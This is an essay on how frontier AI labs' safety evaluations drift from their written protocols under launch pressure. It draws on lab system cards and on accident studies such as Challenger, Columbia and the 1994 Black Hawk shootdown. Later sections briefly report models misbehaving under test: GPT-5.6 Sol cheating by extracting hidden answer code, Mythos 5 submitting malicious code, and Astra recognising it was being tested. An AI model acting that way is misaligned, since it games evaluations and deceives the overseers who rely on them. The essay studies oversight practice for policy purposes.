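# How safety evaluations at AI labs drift from their written protocols under launch pressure

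## What the written protocols require and what counts as drift

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous capabilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, and many have published rules for them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was giving testers days to examine a new model. Testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some of the testing also used checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

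A written protocol is the documented set of rules for an evaluation. It sets out what to test, which version of the model to use, how and when to test it, what threshold to apply and whose approval is needed. Procedural drift occurs when normal practice gradually moves away from that protocol, mostly without announcement. Launch pressure, the push to release by a certain date, is one suspected cause.

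### What a safety framework contains

The public part of the protocol is the safety framework, a lab's published policy linking evaluation results to safeguards and release decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an AI safety non-profit. Most frameworks use if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold, the framework requires stronger safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that this called for stronger safeguards.

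The frameworks differ in what they require of testing. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight and a way to update the policy, but by METR's count only nine specify when evaluations must happen. Only seven commit to full elicitation, meaning a serious effort to draw out everything a model can do. The Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI frameworks do neither. A rushed test at one of those companies might be inadequate, but it would be hard to call it a departure from the framework.

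Vague wording also makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they found that phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify some of the most serious actions, such as pausing development. They scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

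### One evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force. The *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's public report on the model's capabilities, evaluations and safeguards, describes what the staff did. One test, a virology trial, passes through every stage.

The policy requires Anthropic to map the most likely and consequential threats (who the attacker is, what route they would take, and which missing skill holds them back) and argue that it hasn't left out any substantial ones. The relevant threshold, CBRN-4, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it by substantially helping the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic defines this more concretely as raising a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level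 of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

Nobody can test that directly, so the next stage is to design a proxy. Deloitte, the consulting firm, designed an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. PhD-level experts had to work out a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and a rubric counted their critical failures, out of a possible 18. If the group using the model averaged more than 1.8, Anthropic would treat the result as a rule-out, meaning evidence that the model had not reached the threshold. A lower average would not prove the model dangerous, only that this test could not rule the danger out. The cutoff was 4.5 in earlier rounds, but Anthropic lowered it after consulting experts, so a model must now help more before the result raises concern.

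The lab must then choose which checkpoints to test. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several, including the final one, and cautiously reported the highest score from any of them. The uplift trials and the expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, used an earlier checkpoint "due to their longer time requirement". This was a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The policy calls for such a version because an attacker might get around the refusals. Version 2.2 doesn't specify how close the tested checkpoint must be to the released model. Anthropic justified its choice by comparing the two versions' automated scores, which indicated similar capabilities. That offers some reassurance, but the automated tests had largely stopped being informative about the threshold, which is why the human trials mattered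 so much in this case.

The policy sets the standard for elicitation by what a realistic attacker could achieve with expert prompting, further training and scaffolding (software that gives the model tools and lets it work through long tasks). In a trial with human participants, the time allowed also matters. The Opus 4.6 groups had three days and averaged 6.6 critical failures. Groups using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had four days and averaged 5.6, while those using the older Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4. More time went with fewer failures, and Anthropic acknowledged that the trial conditions may explain some of the difference.

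The result, 6.6, ruled out the threshold under both the old line and the new one, but no single score decides the matter. The policy also calls for staff to check that results reflect the model's ability and not a flaw in the test, and to forecast informally how much scores might rise before the next round. The specialist teams then summarize their findings in a report, and a separate group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, writes a critique of it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive both documents and make the final determination together. Under version 2.2, before deploying a model, they must share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes, but neither has to approve it.

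Publication is the last stage, and some documents can come out after the launch. The system card for Opus 4.6 was out by February 6, and a companion report on the risk of sabotage by the model followed on February 10.

Anthropic has since rewritten these rules. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the main document is a Risk Report every three to six months, which the same two executives approve. The company now also promises to track and report noteworthy deviations from the safeguards it describes there, but this promise does not obviously extend to how staff run evaluations.

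### Where a launch date presses

Staff can map threats and design tests months ahead, but any work that needs the final model has to fit between the end of training and the release. Automated tests can mostly fit in that time, but a trial that needs recruited experts, several days of their work and then grading often can't, unless the lab delays the launch, shortens the trial or starts it early on an older checkpoint.

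Outside testers and the people who keep the tests running are under the same pressure. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week to red-team Opus 4.6, and Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to fix its own evaluation software "under time pressure". Internal critique and sign-off are probably the most exposed stages because they come last, and a reviewer who finds a serious flaw two days before launch is in effect asking for a delay.

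Safety rules can create time pressure too. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic later concluded that this had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Skimping on tests should therefore have made release harder, because the company would have had less evidence that the model fell short. But the rule works only if the people judging the evidence are willing to call it inadequate, and one of the two judges was the chief executive, who presumably also cared about the launch date.

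### One old checkpoint, several explanations

If a lab's protocol requires an uplift trial on the final model but the lab runs it on a checkpoint from three weeks earlier, the mismatch may have several quite different explanations.

The final model may have been late and the experts already booked, so the team used the version it had. This is a workaround, in which people replace a prescribed step with something else so they can finish the task despite an obstacle.

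Or the team may have thought the rule suited its situation poorly. Perhaps the older checkpoint refuses fewer requests and so reveals more of what the model can do, and the team adds a short retest of the final version to catch any late gains in capability. Fitting a rule to circumstances in this way is a local adaptation, and it can make an evaluation better or worse than the prescribed one.

Drift happens over more than one release. The team uses an older checkpoint again for the next release, and a still older one for the release after that. Such habits settle in largely because nothing bad follows. After a year, new staff learn that trials run on "a recent checkpoint", although nobody ever decided that they should.

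A deliberate violation is different again. Someone knows that the rule applies, has no authority to waive it, and runs the old checkpoint anyway.

Finally, the lab may have changed the rule to "the final model or a comparable checkpoint" before the trial. This is open revision if the lab publishes the change. Practice then matches the text, although the new rule may be weaker. Labs often revise their rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments when a company publishes no change log with reasons.

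These categories can turn into one another. A workaround that people repeat for long enough becomes drift, and drift that a lab notices and writes into its policy becomes revision. Recorded deviations, meaning departures that someone has written down, justified and had approved, help distinguish the cases because they show who knew, who agreed and how often it has happened. A record doesn't make an old checkpoint any safer to rely on.

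A rival explanation is that managers decided to do less. If an OpenAI executive with the authority to set the testing schedule cut it to days, that was a decision, not drift. A more recent dispute raises the same possibility. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). If the report is right, disbanding the team was also a management decision.

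Unnoticed lapses and deliberate cuts need different remedies. Checklists, audits and better-designed procedures can catch a team that has departed from its protocol without noticing, but they do much less to stop a chief executive who is entitled to order a shorter test. A decision to do less may also be defensible. OpenAI pointed in 2025 to efficiency gains from automated testing, and if automation does the same work faster, shortening the testing period does less harm than it seems to. Both explanations can also apply at once. A manager who sets a launch date without mentioning testing has not ordered staff to cut it, but has left them to work out how to meet the date.

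### What outsiders can see

To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need evaluation logs showing which checkpoint was tested on which day, for how long, and who approved it. Labs seldom release these logs, so outsiders mostly work from policy texts, system cards, leaks and the labs' own admissions. Policy texts record what a company intended, companies write their own system cards, and leaks tend to come from people with a grievance or a worry, who may be right but rarely see the whole process.

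Admissions are the most informative of these, and they are rare. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four lapses:

- It had finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy.
- It had left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
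- In one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case and said the three extra days had improved the elicitation. That may well be true, but it is the company's own judgement. The missing techniques were recorded in an internal report, where an outsider could not have found them.

A lab that publishes its lapses will look worse in such a list than one that doesn't, and Anthropic appears so often in the public evidence partly because of how much it discloses.

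Independent checks could correct for this, but there have been few. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that external assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks "remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. They also identified a gap in the evidence on how far companies are meeting their voluntary commitments, and what gets in the way when they don't. Some of those commitments now have legal force. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear.

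## Why organizations drift from procedures that seem to work

Labs disclose little about how their staff run evaluations, so the main theories of drift come from other fields, mostly from accidents where investigators could read the logs and question the people involved. The theories disagree about whether the work departs from the standard or the standard itself changes, and about whether drift is usually a problem.

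### Pressure toward the boundary

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Beyond one the organization goes broke, beyond another the workload becomes unbearable, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

No procedure settles every detail of a job, so people try small variations, which Jens Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Two pressures soon give these variations a direction. Managers press for lower costs to avoid financial failure, and workers find easier ways of doing things to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures move work toward the limit of safe operation, and crossing that limit may cause an accident. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only while people keep them up.

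Extra layers of protection can make drift harder to notice. Hazardous plants rely on several defences, so neglecting one usually has no visible effect. How far one worker can safely depart from procedure depends on what other people have done to the other defences, which that worker often can't see. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and docking had each made economies that looked reasonable given what they could see. After that, an ordinary variation in one person's behaviour was enough to cause the disaster. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided that slip, another would very likely have sunk the ship later.

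### When the accepted standard moves

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster rocket. All seven crew members died. The design goal was zero failures in those joints, yet 14 of the 24 earlier flights had damaged the seals, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a page from a course on risk engineering.

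The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. According to Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she found that nobody had broken a rule or gambled with lives they understood to be at risk. The official inquiry and the press had concluded that managers knowingly overrode their engineers to stay on schedule and within budget.

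Vaughan's explanation is the normalization of deviance, in which people who repeatedly see a warning sign come to treat it as normal. When shuttle engineers found a damaged seal, NASA formally acknowledged a possible danger. The engineers ran tests and concluded that they understood the damage, the program officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew and returned. When worse damage turned up, the engineers compared it with the damage they had last accepted instead of with the original design, so each step looked small. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that even the worst erosion had not made a joint fail, so the repair never seemed urgent. NASA waived the requirement and kept flying while its engineers worked on the problem.

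Rasmussen describes work that moves toward a boundary, whereas Vaughan describes a change in what staff consider an acceptable result. In Vaughan's account, NASA staff held every review and signed every waiver, so an auditor who checked only whether they had followed procedures might have found everything in order.

### A launch date and a piece of foam

NASA lost its second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Foam insulation broke off the fuel tank during the launch on January 16 and struck the left wing, and the shuttle burned up on its return 16 days later. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris. But debris had damaged shuttles on every flight, and staff had come to see the damage as a repair job between missions, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

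The board also examined NASA's launch date for Node 2, a section of the International Space Station. In 2001, when the station was over budget and behind schedule, NASA planned to launch Node 2 on February 19, 2004. The date was realistic at first, but NASA kept it even as delays used up the spare days, until it needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Program managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the spare days left before Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch. To save time, the programs cut the scope of some tests, ran more tasks in parallel, planned work over the holidays, and skipped or deferred some tests that they had previously called requirements.

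In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a space shuttle's external tank and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "In-Flight Anomaly", which would have obliged the agency to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had given that classification to every earlier foam loss they knew of from that part of the tank. This time they assigned an "action" to find the cause, due after the next launch, and later let the deadline slip until after Columbia's flight.

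At the review before that next launch, the manager of the tank project argued that foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of losing no foam from the same area at 99%. The board later calculated that such losses had occurred on about 10% of flights. Linda Ham, a manager who attended the review and did not object, later chaired the team overseeing Columbia's mission. While the shuttle was in orbit, she wrote to a colleague that the rationale had been "lousy".

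The evidence that the date affected the foam decision is circumstantial, and the board wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strikes. The board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure and every worker had reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*), and the board believed the workers. It also quoted the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped to investigate Challenger. He wrote that when engineers can't work fast enough to satisfy cautious criteria, people alter the criteria, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", so that they can still certify the flight in time.

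### What ten clean releases prove

An evaluation team could easily make a version of the argument from 112 flights, but a run of clean releases doesn't show that a skipped step is unnecessary, because such a run can be likely even if the step matters. Suppose a team has stopped retesting the final version of each model, and that the retest would catch a serious problem once in 50 releases. If releases are independent, the chance of getting through ten of them without such a problem is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

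Now take someone who began at even odds between two possibilities: that the retest is useless, and that it catches one serious problem in 50 releases. If it is useless, ten clean releases were certain. If it is useful, they were 82% likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the retest is useless becomes:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82) ≈ 0.55

The team has skipped the step in ten straight releases without seeing a problem, which should raise its confidence that the step is unnecessary from 50% to 55%. To reach 95% on this evidence alone, it would need about 146 such releases, or about twelve years of monthly releases.

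Even this assumes that the team would notice a serious problem. If only one in five missed problems were ever discovered, a team that had dropped a useful step would still have a 96% chance of seeing ten apparently clean releases in a row, and the estimate should rise only to 51%. By contrast, the team can see the hours it saves on every release.

The foam argument was weak for the same reason. Even if foam had a 1-in-100 chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA would have had about a one-in-three chance of flying 112 times without losing a shuttle to it. Besides the count of safe landings, NASA's engineers had evidence of eroded seals and gouged tiles, which should have made them more worried. But many people took the safe return of a damaged shuttle as evidence that it could withstand the damage.

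The team may still have been right to drop the retest, for example if it takes a week and the problems it catches are fairly mild. But that decision should rest on how much time and effort the retest takes and how bad the problems are, and ten clean releases provide hardly any evidence about either.

### Separate routines in one airspace

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The weather was clear, and the same airborne radar plane was controlling both flights.

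In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer and organizational researcher, explained the 1994 shootdown of two US Army helicopters by US fighter jets over northern Iraq as a result of "practical drift", the gradual movement of practice away from written procedure. Planners write rules for tightly coupled situations, in which each group's actions directly affect the others and have to fit together. On most days the groups hardly affect each other, so the rules seem excessive and each group settles into a routine that suits its own task. Those routines become legitimate simply because people repeat them and nothing happens. When a tightly coupled situation arises, each group follows its own routine while assuming that the others are following the rules.

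Much of what happened that day fits this pattern. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes written orders that required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any allied aircraft entered. The Black Hawk helicopters had an official exception because they so often visited a town just inside the zone, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopter crews also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. The operation's commander later testified that staff had presented this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. It could have worked only if the F-15 pilots had switched their radios to an ordinary mode, and their orders to do this for several types of aircraft did not include Black Hawks. These mismatches had little chance to show because fighters and helicopters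 flew at different altitudes and seldom met.

Leveson and colleagues place more of the responsibility on commanders, who in their view had approved local arrangements without making sure they worked together. Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed a way to talk to the fighters. They got new radios after the accident. If the complaint reached someone who could have acted on it, the dangerous practice had not developed unnoticed.

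### The people who imagine the work

People who write procedures have to imagine the work in advance, often away from where it is done and with outdated information. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2017) calls this picture work-as-imagined and contrasts it with work-as-done. He thinks it is impossible to prescribe work precisely, because conditions, demands and resources keep changing. Chip and drug makers come close, at considerable cost. He recommends that managers find out what shapes the work and keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force the work to match the document or rewrite the document to match the work.

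Hollnagel also disputes which way organizations drift. In an earlier text that *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, he says the movement is normally "a drift to success", in which people gradually learn to handle uncertainty.

In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) found two models in the research on workplace safety rules. In the top-down model, rules are fixed and comprehensive, and departures are violations that managers should eliminate. In the bottom-up model, rules are provisional and local, and adapting them to circumstances is a large part of a worker's competence. Hale and Borys then tried to combine the two models in a scheme for managing rules.

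Rasmussen's and Vaughan's accounts only partly fit the top-down model. Rasmussen considered many of the violations he studied quite rational given the workload, and noted that public servants can go on strike just by following their rules exactly.

The type of rule also matters. Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, distinguish goals such as "drive safely", process rules such as assessing the risks before a new task, and action rules such as wearing a hard hat on a building site. Compliance with action rules is easy to check, but the more specific the rules, the more exceptions arise, and obeying one can occasionally be dangerous. Anthropic's old three-month testing requirement was an action rule, so the company could tell that it had finished one round late.

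### How well the theories hold up

The shuttle, ferry and helicopter studies all started from a disaster and worked backward. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified over 130 mistakes, but nobody knows how many they would have found if they had examined an uneventful day just as closely. Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, argued that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. If he is right, finding departures before an accident is weak evidence that they caused it. Rasmussen similarly conceded that, because people so rarely follow rules to the letter, it is easy after an accident to find someone who broke one by following established practice.

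Vaughan tried to avoid the problem by reconstructing what people knew at the time. In *System Effects*, a later comparison of the two shuttle accidents, she points out that many parts performed unexpectedly on every mission, so eroded seals and falling foam did not stand out as they do now. That makes the engineers' judgement easier to understand, but it doesn't establish how often the same habits of mind lead to disaster. To learn that, someone would have to study programs that normalized odd results and came to no harm. According to Hollnagel, organizations rarely examine work that has gone well.

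The theory of drift is also difficult to disprove. An accident that follows shortcuts counts as evidence for it, but if there is no accident, its supporters can say that one hasn't happened yet or that the boundary was further away than it seemed. People usually can't locate Rasmussen's boundary beforehand, and new technology can move it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation study, reproduced the migration he described, so the idea is at least coherent. But a simulation built on his assumptions can't show whether real organizations behave that way. A lab with good logs could run a better test by checking predictions made in advance. If Rasmussen is right, people should abandon steps sooner when nobody notices the omission than when it causes trouble the same day, and shortcuts should become more common as a deadline approaches.

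Deliberate management choice is a serious rival explanation to drift in the Columbia case. The programs' managers showed the head of NASA charts of the reduced inspections and shorter tests, so these were recorded decisions. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that small amounts of risk had added up until managers no longer knew how much they were taking, and were in effect gambling. I would call that drift in the overall level of risk, produced by deliberate choices. A more cynical possibility is that someone plans the small steps in advance because people would resist the whole change at once. From outside, this could look the same as drift, at least for a while.

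### Which parts fit evaluation teams

An evaluation team's mistakes rarely show. A dangerous capability that testers miss causes harm only if someone discovers it, wants to misuse it and gets past the safeguards. Even then, investigators might never trace the harm to the model. Rasmussen's account of decaying defences fits this situation well. A lab has several layers of protection, including its own tests, outside testers and safeguards on the released model, and people working on one layer may relax because they count on the others. In the retest example, such a team would probably be nearer to 51% than 55%.

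Vaughan's theory applies only when people repeatedly see a warning and explain it away. NASA could recover its seals and inspect the damage. Evaluators have less physical evidence, but scores that creep toward a threshold could be a similar repeated warning. A single change of standard, such as the relaxed cutoff in Anthropic's virology trial, is poor evidence of normalization unless it belongs to a series in which each change was justified by comparison with the one before.

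Hollnagel's optimism is harder to apply to safety evaluations, because an evaluation team has little chance to learn which adaptations work. An air traffic controller knows at the end of a shift whether the planes landed safely, but an evaluation team may not find out for months, if ever, whether its shorter test was good enough. Hollnagel's point about imagined work fits better, since the Anthropic staff who replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks may well have known more than the people who wrote the policy.

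Snook's theory fits the way labs divide the work. Several groups inside and outside Anthropic shared the work on Opus 4.6, and any of them could have wrongly assumed that another was following the written protocol. These groups can work fairly independently until the last days before a launch, when a late checkpoint delays everyone. An evaluation lead usually has time to ask a colleague which checkpoint they tested, whereas the F-15 pilots had only minutes to identify the helicopters, so a lab should find this sort of failure easier to prevent.

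Drift also takes time, and labs may change too quickly for it to develop. They often rewrite their policies, and each new model can call for new tests, so habits have less chance to settle. Staff may have trouble knowing what the current protocol is, but that is a different problem from drift.

The Columbia case applies best to labs where the people responsible for a launch date also judge the safety evidence. While Ham was overseeing Columbia's mission, she was also preparing the next launch, and most of her questions about the foam strike were about what it meant for that launch. Anthropic's chief executive had a similar double role under version 2.2 of the company's policy.

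## How shorter testing windows weaken an evaluation

The testing window is the time between testers receiving a model and the deadline for their results. If a model is late and its launch date doesn't change, the window shrinks, which weakens most the parts of an evaluation that depend on people.

### What testers give up first

Labs don't usually announce what they drop when time runs short, but the nature of the work suggests a rough order for the cuts, and some published results fit it.

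Elicitation is easy to cut because it has no natural end. A team can always try another prompt, build better tools or train the model further on the task. It can also stop at any point and still have a score, though that score may be too low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat, well below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. But Astra had refused to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used the higher, more cautious figure, which takes almost no time to calculate. To find the true score, staff would need to run and grade a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

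Teams can also easily save time by cutting repeated runs. A team that makes 20 attempts at a task instead of 500 can still report a result, but that result will be much less certain.

Human trials may not fit into the testing window, as happened with Anthropic's virology trial for Opus 4.6. For Astra, OpenAI relied partly on earlier laboratory studies with human participants, and said further studies might change its conclusion about the model's biological capabilities.

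Outside testers usually have to work within the time the lab gives them. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how easily a monitor could catch Astra misbehaving, it finished four tests that didn't require the model to act over many steps but could not complete the ones that did. It said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

Evaluators can't schedule the investigation of odd results because they don't know beforehand how many there will be. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the hours a human would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, in one case by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it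 counted them as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR did not attribute the problem to a lack of time. However, a hurried team that looked only at the scores could have published the higher figure without noticing the cheating.

Critique is the last step of an evaluation, so it is limited to whatever time remains. OpenAI published the Astra system card on September 3, 2026, and corrected the card's scores on a health benchmark 19 days later because staff had configured the test wrongly. A second reader might catch this sort of mistake before publication, though nothing suggests that haste caused this one.

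When the testing window shrinks, labs still run the headline benchmarks because staff have already automated them and can start them within hours of receiving a model. The marketing team probably wants the scores too, and readers expect to see them next to the previous model's. Readers would notice if a benchmark were missing from the table, but not if a week of elicitation had been cut.

### One week for GPT-4o

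In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush. One of them said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

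A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that testing had been limited to a single week and agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", but said the team had enough time to complete the tests. The team had anticipated the problem and agreed with company leaders in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed in the weeks before the launch and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future.

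Both sides therefore agree that testing took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough. The fallback plan was a good idea because a bad result would no longer have meant missing the launch date. But it could help only if a week of testing was long enough to produce a bad result and someone had time to recognize it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time for its analysis.

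The week was also only part of the testing. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside red-teamers had been working with successive versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before launch.

Critics of the release listed other departures from the Preparedness Framework:

- OpenAI had said it would publish a scorecard of its risk ratings, but at launch it said only that GPT-4o did not score above medium risk in any category.
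- It did not publish the evaluations themselves, although the framework strongly suggested that it would and its commitments to the White House also called for this.
- It may have gone without third-party audits, though it had never promised to hold them at any particular frequency.

Most of this concerns disclosure, which a company can fix later. OpenAI eventually published a system card for GPT-4o. The card covers red-teaming up to late June, so it must have come out at least six weeks after the launch.

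More importantly, the critics argued that OpenAI's framework seemed to rely on testing the final model. If it did, rushing that test was a bigger problem for OpenAI than it would have been for a lab whose policy relied on a safety margin between earlier tests. But the framework's wording was ambiguous, and OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o itself, not an earlier version.

### The reports of April 2025

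According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was giving testers days to test its models, compared with six months for GPT-4.

OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models (giving them extra training) to see how much they could help with tasks such as making biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the Financial Times found OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, the only such result was for GPT-4o. This form of elicitation is expensive and requires custom data and outside experts, so it is likely to be dropped when testing time is short.

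A person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A testing period of a few days would have ended long before then. However, GPT-4's testers presumably spent much of those two months inventing tests that later teams could reuse, so finding the same capabilities might take much less time now.

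Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said there was no standard requirement for tests such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. Some outside testers had more than a few days. METR, for example, reported three weeks of work on o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released that same month.

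### How long the windows are now

The table shows how long outside testers reportedly had with some recent models. The Astra figure comes from OpenAI, and miclchen collected the others from system cards and testers' reports with the help of an AI model, then spot-checked the results.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
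| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
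| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

Testing windows did not shorten steadily. METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview a year earlier. The 2026 entries are all short, but they come from different testers doing different work, and many labs don't disclose testing times. The figures also don't include the time the labs' own staff had, which may be much longer.

Still, almost every window is much shorter than the published norms. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, an industry standard, lists the same figure as often necessary for substantially new systems. The window for GPT-5 came closest, because METR received its first version of the model four weeks before the release.

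Testers' own statements show the effect of a short window better than the number of days does. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the model's release. It expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo did test Astra, but said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. It cited the limited testing window and how often Astra's reasoning showed that the model knew it was being tested.

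UK AISI had no pre-release testing window for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, although it had tested the previous version, Mythos 5. eWeek treated the reason as an open question. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had by then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations because Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code during one of AISI's tests.

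Labs do sometimes delay or cancel launches. OpenAI dropped a planned release in September 2026, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). In June, at the US government's request, the company had first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. It planned to make the model generally available in the following weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). A staged release gives testers more time before most people can use the model, though some people are already using it.

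### What twenty attempts can miss

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.99^n

If a model has a 1% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, a team that runs 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one success, compared with about 99% for 500 attempts. With only 20 attempts, the team would most likely see no successes and might conclude that the model can't do the task. A team that sees no successes in 20 attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 14%, whereas after 500 failures it can rule out rates above about 0.6%.

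The number of attempts that fit in a testing window depends on the lab's computing capacity. Say each attempt takes eight hours and the lab can run 20 at a time. In one day it can make 60 attempts, which gives it a 45% chance of seeing a success, and in three days it can make 180, which raises the chance to 84%. A lab that could run all 500 attempts at once would need only eight hours.

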